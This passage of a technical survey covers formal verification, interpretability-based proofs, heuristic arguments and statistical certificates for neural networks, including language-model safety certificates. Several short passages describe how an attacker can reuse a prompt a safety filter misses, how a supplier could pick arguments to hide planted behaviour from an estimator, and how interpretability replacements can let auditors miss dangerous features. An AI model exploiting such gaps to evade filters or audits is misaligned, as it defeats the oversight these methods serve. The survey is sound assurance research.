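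Small overestimates can grow quickly in this process. Suppose a controller halves a car's distance y from the centre of its lane at every step, so that y becomes y − 0.5y. A car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within a millimetre of it after ten steps. As in the earlier example of x − x, interval bounds treat the two terms as unrelated, so they give a range of ±1.5 m after one step and about ±58 m after ten. With zonotopes, y is the unknown e₁ and the correction is −0.5e₁, so the new position is exactly 0.5e₁. Verifiers for control loops use zonotopes or related methods to track such dependencies through both the network and the equations of motion.

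One of the benchmarks concerns a car that follows another. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons and issues a command every 0.1 s. The two cars start 79 to 100 m apart, with the front car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the rear car at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the front car brakes suddenly. The verifier has to show that for the next 5 s, or 50 commands, the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 s. This proof needs no invariant, but it covers only those 5 s. The proof by Prebet and colleagues about two cars in one lane has no time limit because it relies on an invariant.

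The starting sets are often very small. In a benchmark with a simple model of a car, the starting position varies by 0.05 in each direction, and the car must reach a small region around the origin within 10 s. Covering a realistic range of starting positions would require repeating the calculation for many such squares or finding better bounds.

Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, and the advice given in one second determines which network runs in the next. The pilot may also respond with any of several accelerations. The verifier therefore has to check many possible sequences of advice and response, although each network has only 100 hidden neurons.

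Before attempting a proof, the CORA verifier simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA repeats that run using sets, because an ordinary simulation contains rounding and approximation errors. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to apply such methods to very large networks and to reason about networks as parts of physical systems.

### How far this is from language models

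The sentence classifiers are the part of the VNN-COMP contest closest to language. One recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. Their developers took a sentence, produced variants with spelling mistakes, changed words or different phrasing, and used an existing language model to convert each variant into 30 numbers. They took the smallest box containing these points, and the verifiers' task was to prove that a small network assigns every point in the box to the same class.

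The verified part has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, so a rewording of the same question may produce numbers outside the box. A counterexample is hard to interpret because the point the verifier finds may not correspond to any sentence. α,β-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 claims, although the developers had trained the networks to resist such changes.

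*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the next-word prediction of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments. The method checks whether the model's prediction stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. The paper tests 50 text samples at each of three sizes of change. The method estimates how far the model departs from a linear approximation and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Sampling and attacks exposed some false guarantees with a factor of 1.5, but none with a factor of 2 in 450 trials, 150 of them on GPT-2 and the others on a smaller model. At one of the three sizes, the larger factor reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40%.

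The factor was chosen because it held in 450 trials. That is experimental evidence but not a sound proof, since the next sample might need a factor of 2.1. The certified share fell to 40% at a permitted change of 0.002, and replacing one word with another normally moves the model's internal numbers much further. The result therefore applies more to small disturbances inside the model than to different texts a user might type.

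*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies CORA to language models, notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so their bounds may be too wide to prove anything useful.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about two million times as many as the larger transformer in VNN-COMP. The checks on that transformer also cover only one calculation, on inputs close to a single image, whereas a language model that writes 500 words performs at least 500 calculations in a loop. A verifier would have to follow sets of texts through the model, as verifiers for control loops follow sets of positions, but through billions of parameters instead of a few hundred neurons.

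## Proofs built on an account of how the network works

The verifiers in VNN-COMP calculate with a network's weights without using an account of what the weights are for. The seL4 team could turn the reasons behind the kernel's design into invariants. Nobody recorded such reasons for a trained network, but researchers can try to recover them from the weights and use what they find to shorten a proof.

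*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's calculation into steps that people can describe. For example, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes a transformer trained to decide whether a formula made of two-variable clauses is satisfiable, in which the early layers split the formula into clauses and the later layers try out values for the variables.

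### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced proofs of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has a single attention step and no ReLUs. Finding the largest number has a complete specification, unlike recognising a pedestrian, so the only difficulty is the proof.

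Each proof shows that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of all possible lists. The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists of four numbers, and checking them all takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. This gives the exact share, which averages 99.92% over the 151 networks. For lists of eight numbers, the same proof would take more than 30 million times as many operations. Gross and colleagues chose four because it was the longest length for which they could feasibly check every case.

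To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues examined the weights of one network and then confirmed that the others worked in much the same way. A number's attention weight grows on average by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number rises by 1, so a number 5 higher than another gets about 480 times its weight. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output. The order of the list and a direct connection from the last number to the output have little effect. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the part of the attention scores that depends on order.

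### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies. In each, a program calculates a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this number cannot exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. They wrote each argument once and repeated only the calculation for each network. A mistake in the account of how a network works therefore lowers the calculated number but cannot produce a false guarantee.

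The *cubic* proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the list is 50, 20, 10, 30, and take one particular wrong answer. Each number in the list adds to or subtracts from the wrong answer's lead over 50, and the network avoids that answer if the total is negative. Suppose that 50 and the final 30 together contribute −6, while each 20 contributes 1 and each 10 contributes 2, whatever their order. The total is −3, which is halfway between the totals for two simpler lists, −4 for 50, 20, 20, 30 and −2 for 50, 10, 10, 30. So if the network avoids the wrong answer on both simpler lists, it must also avoid it on the original.

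The proof therefore only has to cover lists with at most three different numbers, which means at most 64³ = 262,144 choices of numbers. Order does matter slightly in the real networks, so the proof assumes the worst order each time. This is one reason the accuracy it proves is lower than the true accuracy.

The *sub-cubic* proofs consider pairs of numbers instead of triples. Numbers well below the maximum get so little weight that the proof can group them and assume each does as much harm as the worst of them. This saves work but makes the bound much weaker.

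How much weaker the bound is depends on how the terms are grouped. Suppose a calculation adds two parts, y and z − y, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. The sum is z, so its minimum is 0. Adding the minimums of the two parts gives 0 − 10 = −10, because the first minimum uses y = 0 and the second uses y = 10. Interval bounds on x − x were loose for the same reason. A better method takes the average of the second part over z, which is 0.5 − y, and moves it into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5, the rest of the second part is at least −0.5, and the bound is exactly 0. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick", and without it the proved accuracy in the table falls by half.

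| Proof | Choices of numbers to go through | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 64⁴ | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Up to 64³ | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Up to 64² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | Up to 64² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every list, and would need only about four times as many operations for lists of eight numbers. But it does not rule out failures on some 790,000 lists, although the average network fails on only about 13,000. It also does not show which lists those are. A proof of 95.3% accuracy would be of little use for a controller that must never cause a collision.

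### Why unexplained parts cost so much

The attention scores in these networks form a table of 64 rows and 64 columns, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number that might receive attention. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of it. Every row is almost the same and rises steadily from left to right. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A short proof can replace the table with the pattern, but since nobody knows what the small remainder does, the proof has to assume that it always pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

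Assuming that all the errors add up in the same direction is usually far too pessimistic. If a calculation adds up 100 errors of 0.01 each, the worst possible total is 1, but the total is typically about 0.1 if their signs are random. A proof can use the smaller figure only if someone can show that the errors largely cancel.

The table of attention scores is a product of smaller tables of weights. Gross and colleagues simplified each smaller table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed any useful accuracy. Multiplying the tables out would avoid this problem, but the simplification was meant to save that computation.

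The researchers found that, among proofs of equal length, the bounds tended to be tighter when the account fit the network better, meaning that the network's table was closer to the simple pattern. But they also suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to build up in a network. If so, better interpretability will not remove the obstacle, because in those cases there is no such reason to find.

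### Other tasks and larger models

In their original work, Gross and colleagues also applied the method to another 604 networks trained on lists of various lengths. Later work covers other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine rearrangements of a few objects, for instance by predicting the result of doing one rearrangement after another. Two earlier teams had given different accounts of how such a network works. The paper turns both accounts and a new one into proofs, and the new account gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends comparing mechanistic explanations in general this way. The comparison is useful even when nobody needs the guarantee, because people can easily write several plausible accounts of a network and otherwise struggle to rank them.

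In all these cases, people had to work out a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to automate this step, using a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories. A *crosscoder* is a second network, trained to describe the model's internal numbers at many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows the crosscoder's description from layer to layer and bounds how far the real model can depart from it. If e is the bound after one layer, then the bound after the next layer is

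K × e + s,

where K is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, and s is the new error that arises there. Suppose K = 2 and s = 0.01 at every layer. The bound is 0.01 after the first layer, 0.03 after the second and 0.07 after the third. After ten layers it is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error that any single layer introduced.

Part of s comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof accounts for only the strongest feature at each neuron and treats the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplies about 30% of the total input that features send to a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's middle layer preserved 63% of what the full description achieved there,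 compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

This makes a proof easier, but not yet possible for the whole model. The paper reports meaningful bounds only within single layers. The crosscoder's description was also a worse substitute for later layers. It preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's performance on average, but only 13% of the last layer's.

### Proving that a replacement matches the real layer

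Researchers often describe what a language model computes by describing a second network trained to imitate part of it. They do this because the neurons of a large model tend to respond to several unrelated things. The second network, called an *interpretable replacement network*, imitates one layer. It has many more neurons, called features, and only a few are active for a given text. Each feature has a label in ordinary words. A *sparse autoencoder* reproduces the model's internal numbers at one point, while a *transcoder* reproduces what a layer of neurons does to them. The labels are informative about the model only if the imitation is close.

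*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proves limits on the mismatch. For a given sentence, the method works as follows:

1. It replaces words with synonyms, collects the internal numbers that the variants produce at one layer, and encloses them in a continuous set.
2. It joins the real layer and its replacement into one larger network, which feeds both the same input and returns the difference between their outputs.
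3. A verifier tries to prove that no component of the difference exceeds a limit δ anywhere in the set. The method repeats this with different values to find the smallest δ that the verifier can prove.
4. An attack searches the same set for the largest difference it can find. The true maximum must lie between this value and the proved limit.

On GPT-2, both values grew in the later layers, so the mismatch itself grew, and looser bounds from the verifier don't fully explain the increase.

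The paper then retrains a sparse autoencoder for the sixth layer with a form of certified training, which lowers the proved limit on the mismatch by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder is also easier to read, because it uses about 14 active features at a time, 81% fewer than before.

The features were less stable. The paper compares the 20 most active features for the original sentence with those for its variants. Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee only that 2 or 3 of the 20 would remain among the most active. In tests on five families of language models, paraphrasing a sentence often changed many of the most active features. Some of this instability comes from the models. GPT-2 sometimes predicts a different next word when one word is swapped for a synonym, and a faithful replacement should then change too. Stability alone would be a poor goal, since a replacement that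 always gave the same output would achieve it, just as a constant classifier passes a robustness check.

These proofs cover one layer at a time. Researchers take the set of inputs for each layer from sampled variants rather than calculating it by following every variant through the earlier layers. To connect the proofs, they would have to show that everything one layer can produce lies within the set assumed for the next. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, that set would have to be about five times as large as the one in the proof.

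Even a complete chain would prove only that the replacements compute nearly the same thing as the model. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it, and no theorem guarantees that the summary is correct. A replacement may also have no feature for some dangerous topic. An auditor who reads the features would then miss that topic, however small the proved mismatch is.

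### Estimates that further arguments can change

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of what typically happens might be one alternative to the worst-case assumptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped to fund their project, had already proposed such estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two events as unrelated until someone finds a connection.

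The network from the previous section, ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), shows how this works. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The first neuron is on half the time and the second a quarter of the time. If they were independent, both would be on with probability 1/8. But the second neuron is on only when the first is on, so the correct probability is 1/4. Assuming independence was a reasonable way to make a first estimate, and the relationship between the neurons is a reason to revise it. Christiano and colleagues call such reasoning a *heuristic argument*.

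Their main example is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. Correcting for the known dependence between them raises this estimate by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the corrected estimate agrees well with actual counts. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 would also predict infinitely many pairs of primes, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

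A proof checker either accepts a proof or gives no verdict. Christiano and colleagues want a program that always gives a best guess and updates it as people supply arguments. They list six desired properties, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments and never contradicting a proof it has received, and they know of no program with all six. One candidate tracks correlations between quantities and assumes that any unknown correlation is zero. In one of their examples, it estimates the average of a squared number as −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. Work on a satisfactory definition continues in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024).

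ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proving guarantees about large networks is unworkable because a proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between their parts. It also reports a heuristic argument for the networks that find the largest of four numbers. This argument roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its accuracy estimate is much closer to the true value than the proved bounds are.

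ARC also proposes a way to measure how much an argument explains. Its example is a logic circuit that takes eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, one toss for each possible input, so the surprise is 256 bits. One partial explanation is that the last step is an "or", which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Describing this takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits. The best explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. The circuit therefore computes "A or not A", which is always true, so this explanation is a proof. Describing it takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

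Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, strengthen the case for the approach in one class of networks. They estimate a network's average output over random inputs by tracking averages, correlations and more complex statistics through its layers, without running it on any input. For networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, they prove that random sampling needs *n* times as much computation as their method for the same accuracy, where *n* is the number of neurons in a layer. The theorem requires activation functions that are polynomials, but experiments with ReLUs gave similar results. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse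 than sampling.

The theorem concerns the average error over all random choices of weights, and training makes weights far from random. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the weights stop being random as training proceeds. They expect a method for trained networks to need the training history as well as the final weights.

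### Whether such an estimate counts as a guarantee

People already rely on conclusions they can't prove. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, or that the output of a good cryptographic hash function (a program that scrambles data into a short code) behaves like random bits. People expect randomness in both cases because they have looked for structure and found none. ARC hopes to reach similarly firm conclusions about networks by searching thoroughly enough for structure.

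The strongest evidence so far is the estimate for the four-number networks, but its accuracy is known only because Gross and colleagues could run the networks on every list. Nobody could check an estimate this way for a network too large to run on every list. An estimate may also be too high, which a proved lower bound, however weak, cannot be. Someone who has to vouch for a system therefore needs to know whether they have an estimate or a proved bound.

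More arguments don't always improve the estimate either. Suppose that A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and that the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 changes the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator in this way. A supplier who wants to hide planted behaviour would have a reason to do so, whereas with a full proof it doesn't matter who supplied it or why.

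Some of a language model's behaviour also has no deeper explanation inside the network. It may complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris" because the training texts did. Researchers looking for explanations have to accept many such facts as given. But if they also accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as given, their explanation won't show whether the good behaviour will continue.

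A heuristic argument is therefore a reasoned estimate, not verification, and for trained networks its error has no known limit. Random sampling uses no knowledge of how a network works, but it can come with a stated probability of being wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities leave out the chance that someone will later find an overlooked connection.

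## Statistical guarantees from sampling

A tester who can only run a model and judge its answers can still put an upper limit on how often it fails, provided the tests are independent random draws from the situations in which the model will be used. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or how its rule was obtained, so it is the same for a braking formula, a compiler and a language model.

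### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose that a model fails with probability p in a randomly chosen situation. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which such a clean run had less than a 5% chance. This leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The *Clopper–Pearson* method extends the calculation to any number of failures.

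The 95% describes the testing method, not the particular model. If testers applied the method to many models that fail more than 0.1% of the time, at most about one in 20 of them would pass all 3,000 tests. The bound also covers only the failure rate, and passing every test doesn't show which inputs would cause failures. A model that fails 0.1% of the time and makes a million decisions a day fails about 1,000 times a day.

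### Failure rates too low to test

For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt), and the bound becomes λ ≤ 3/t. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known requirement of this kind, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for equipment in civil aircraft. Testing would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support that figure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The requirement is still reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

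Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it, but the result is much the same. If the observer starts with no useful belief, then after t hours without a failure there is an even chance that the system will run for another t hours without one. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

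*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also published in 1993) makes the same argument using a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

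They also checked whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs found so far. In one program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Both papers are about ordinary software written by people, so this limit does not come from learning. An explicit model's advantage is that its developers may also have evidence from proof. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem. Their 2011 paper *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, distinguishes evidence that a program never fails from evidence that it fails at most at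 a certain rate. A proof is evidence of the first kind, and a completed proof about a learned model would be too.

The number of tests matters more than the hours of operation they represent. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to meet their requirement. Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

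### When use differs from the tests

The bound holds only if each situation is as likely in use as in the tests. Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 5% of snowy scenes and on no others. If 1% of the test scenes are snowy, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and the detector has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. In a winter when 40% of scenes are snowy, the failure rate is 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% bound obtained from 3,000 tests without a failure.

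Testers can allow for some change between the tests and use. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the tests. Here k is 40, so a rate of 0.1% in the tests means at most 4% in use. But the testers have to know k, and no finite k exists if some situations occur in use but never in the tests.

The second braking network that Prebet and colleagues trained, for example, completed 1,000 runs without a crash. This puts an upper bound of 0.3% on its crash rate, but only for starting conditions like the simulator's. The verifier found thousands of other starting conditions that led to crashes.

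An adversary is a more serious problem because they choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. A filter that lets through one harmful prompt in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing all 3,000 tests on randomly drawn harmful prompts. An attacker who finds a prompt the filter misses can send it every time, so the filter's failure rate against that attacker is 100%.

A repair or a new version can also invalidate the result. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can give confidence that it did not. Retraining a network may change every parameter, so its testers also have to start again.

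### Randomised smoothing

For small changes to one input, testers can choose the random distribution themselves and still obtain a guarantee against an adversary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved on two earlier methods with the following procedure:

1. Take an image x with pixel values from 0 to 1, and make many copies. Add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every value in every copy.
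2. Run an ordinary classifier f on the copies. The *smoothed classifier* g is defined as the one that returns whichever class f is most likely to give for such a noisy copy.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound p on the probability of that class, with a stated confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, then g returns the same class for every image closer to x than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), not the largest change in any single pixel.

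To see why the formula holds, suppose f classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "stop sign". If an adversary moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. In the worst case, the copies that f classifies differently all lie beyond a flat boundary at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, and the cloud moves straight towards that boundary. As long as d is less than R, the centre of the cloud stays on the "stop sign" side, so more than half the cloud does too, and g still returns "stop sign".

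Suppose σ = 0.5 and f puts all of 1,000 noisy copies in one class. The zero-failure bound, this time with 99.9% confidence, gives p ≥ 0.001^(1/1,000) = 0.9931. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, R is about 1.23. In a colour photograph with 150,528 values, an adversary could reach that distance by changing every value by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 255. R grows slowly with the number of copies. If all the copies agreed, 10,000 would give R = 1.60, and 100,000 would give 1.91.

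The theorem needs no assumption about f, so it applies to networks of any size. But the guarantee covers only g, and a tiny change to the image may still change f's output. To benefit from the guarantee, engineers have to use g, which means running f many times for each decision, and even this only estimates g's output. With 100 copies per image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds in 2019, and the vote was too close to decide for 12% of images.

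Certification takes longer. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to about 50 of those 50,000 certificates could be false. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports producing certificates with almost ten times less computation. Its method replaces most of the noisy runs with samples from an approximation of the network's behaviour, so whether the bound applies to the network depends on how good that approximation is.

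Classifiers usually perform badly on noisy images unless trained on them. A newer approach cleans each noisy copy with a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) does this with existing networks, including a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also train the classifier on the diffusion model's mistakes. The table compares their ImageNet results with those from 2019. The figures in brackets are the same smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, without a guarantee.

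| Distance | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) |

The progress is substantial, but the newer figures come from only 100 photographs, so the true figure behind the 74% could easily be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Hedayatnia and colleagues call their results the state of the art, but on ImageNet they compare them only with the 2022 method, which *DensePure* (2022) had also reported beating.

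Noise still lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) started from a classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The best of its smoothed versions reached 70% at σ = 1 and 48% at σ = 2. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust at every radius, so certified figures should be read alongside ordinary accuracy, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends.

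### Generalisation bounds

Developers cannot count the training examples as independent tests, because the optimisation procedure selected the model for doing well on them. A model that had only memorised the examples would pass every one. *Generalisation bounds* correct for this selection by accounting for how many models the procedure could have selected.

In the simplest version, developers fix a code in advance that describes every possible model in bits. There are at most 2^K models with descriptions of K bits. A model with failure probability p gets n random examples right with a probability of at most e^(−pn), so the chance that *any* of the 2^K models with at least that failure probability does so is at most 2^K × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives, for a model that makes no errors in training,

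p ≤ (0.69K + 3)/n.

When K = 0, there is only one model to choose from, and the bound reduces to the zero-failure bound. With a million examples, a model that fits into 1,000 bits has a failure rate of at most 0.07%. For a network with 50,000 parameters of 32 bits each, the bound is 111%, which is *vacuous*, meaning that it holds for any model and is therefore useless. With the same data, a short formula gets a much better bound than a large network, whether a person or an algorithm found the formula.

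Developers can still obtain useful bounds for large networks if they can compress the networks enough. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtains such bounds for language models with nearly a billion parameters by training them in a form that takes few bits to describe. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models compressed so heavily produce poor text. It counts individual words and word fragments, instead of whole documents, as data points, which makes the sample size n far larger and allows milder compression. Its bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

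Developers can use these bounds to show that a model's average success at predicting the next word will carry over, to some degree, to new text from the same source as the training text. The bounds give a user no information about the answer to a single question. They also don't measure honesty or harm, since a model can predict false statements very accurately if its training text contains them.

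### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a guarantee for the person who receives an answer. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For 90%, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, record how badly the classifier did, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
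2. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is within the limit.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (leaving ties aside). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and when it is, the returned set contains the correct label. This holds for any classifier, including a useless one, which will return very large sets. A driver-assistance system might get the set "pedestrian or cyclist" and brake for either.

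The 90% is an average over new images and over the choice of the 99, so it does not guarantee 90% for any particular image or group of images. If a tenth of the images show night scenes, a method that always includes the right label by day and never at night also reaches 90%. Like the zero-failure bound, the guarantee no longer holds if the new images come from a different source.

### Failures too rare to sample

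Testers can measure lower failure rates if they know roughly which situations cause failures. In *importance sampling*, they sample dangerous situations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. For example, if they make emergency stops 1,000 times as common as on real roads, they count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash.

*Splitting* divides a rare event into stages. Suppose one simulated run in 100 brings a car within 10 m of the car in front, one in 100 of those continues to within 3 m, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash. The crash rate is then one in a million, but testers can estimate the probability of each stage with a few thousand runs by restarting from the points where earlier runs reached the previous stage.

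Both methods work badly if the tester concentrates on the wrong conditions. A tester who concentrates on emergency stops may never see a crash caused by low sun on a wet road. Splitting also needs a measurable quantity, such as the gap between the cars, that gets steadily worse before a failure. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures tend to come from particular combinations of events that nobody had thought of, rather than from too much of an identifiable stress. A network whose answer changes when a few pixels are altered has the same problem. Heuristic arguments are an attempt to estimate the probability of such failures without sampling.

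A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, so anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the words in a reply to get the exact probability of the whole reply. If someone finds several different harmful replies to a prompt, the probability of a harmful reply to that prompt is certain to be at least the sum of their probabilities.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the case where ordinary sampling finds no harmful replies and so gives a lower bound of zero on their probability. Its method steers text generation towards harmful replies to obtain a higher lower bound that is still rigorous. This can show that a model is more dangerous than it seemed. Showing that the model is safe enough still requires an upper bound, because the true probability could be higher if the search missed a harmful reply.

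### Certificates for language models

Researchers also apply the basic bound to whole language-model systems. *Lumos* (2025) states requirements such as "the reply is safe with probability at least 0.99 for prompts from this distribution". It draws independent prompts, counts the acceptable replies and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval.

*BEAVER* (2025) bounds a model's behaviour on each prompt by calculation rather than sampling, then uses a random sample of prompts to estimate what share of them are risky. For each of five models, it found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in its privacy test were risky. With 300 prompts per task, even a sample with no risky prompts would have shown only that the risky share was below about 1%.

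Each reply also has to be classified as acceptable or not, and when there are thousands of replies, another language model, called a *judge*, usually does this. If a judge detects 80% of harmful replies and never flags a harmless one, a true rate of harmful replies of 0.125% is measured as 0.1%. People can correct for this using the judge's error rates, which they estimate from human-labelled replies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops certificates based on imperfect judges, cautions that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

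*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) instead gives a generalisation bound for the judge itself. The bound works for judges that developers adapted by training a small set of extra parameters, because those parameters take few bits to describe. Retraining all the parameters would usually make the description too long.

The table lists the distribution behind each certificate.

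| Source | What the certificate bounds | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Lumos* | Share of acceptable replies | Prompts from a stated distribution, such as attempts to elicit harm |
| *BEAVER* | Share of risky prompts | Prompts for one task, such as adversarial contexts that test privacy |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | Probability of a harmful reply | One model's random replies to one prompt, at a fixed setting for randomness |
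| *Noisy but Valid* | A model's failure rate, as measured with an imperfect judge | Data like the human-labelled examples used for calibration |
| *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* | The judge's error rate | Replies from one model to one distribution of prompts, with fixed instructions and settings |

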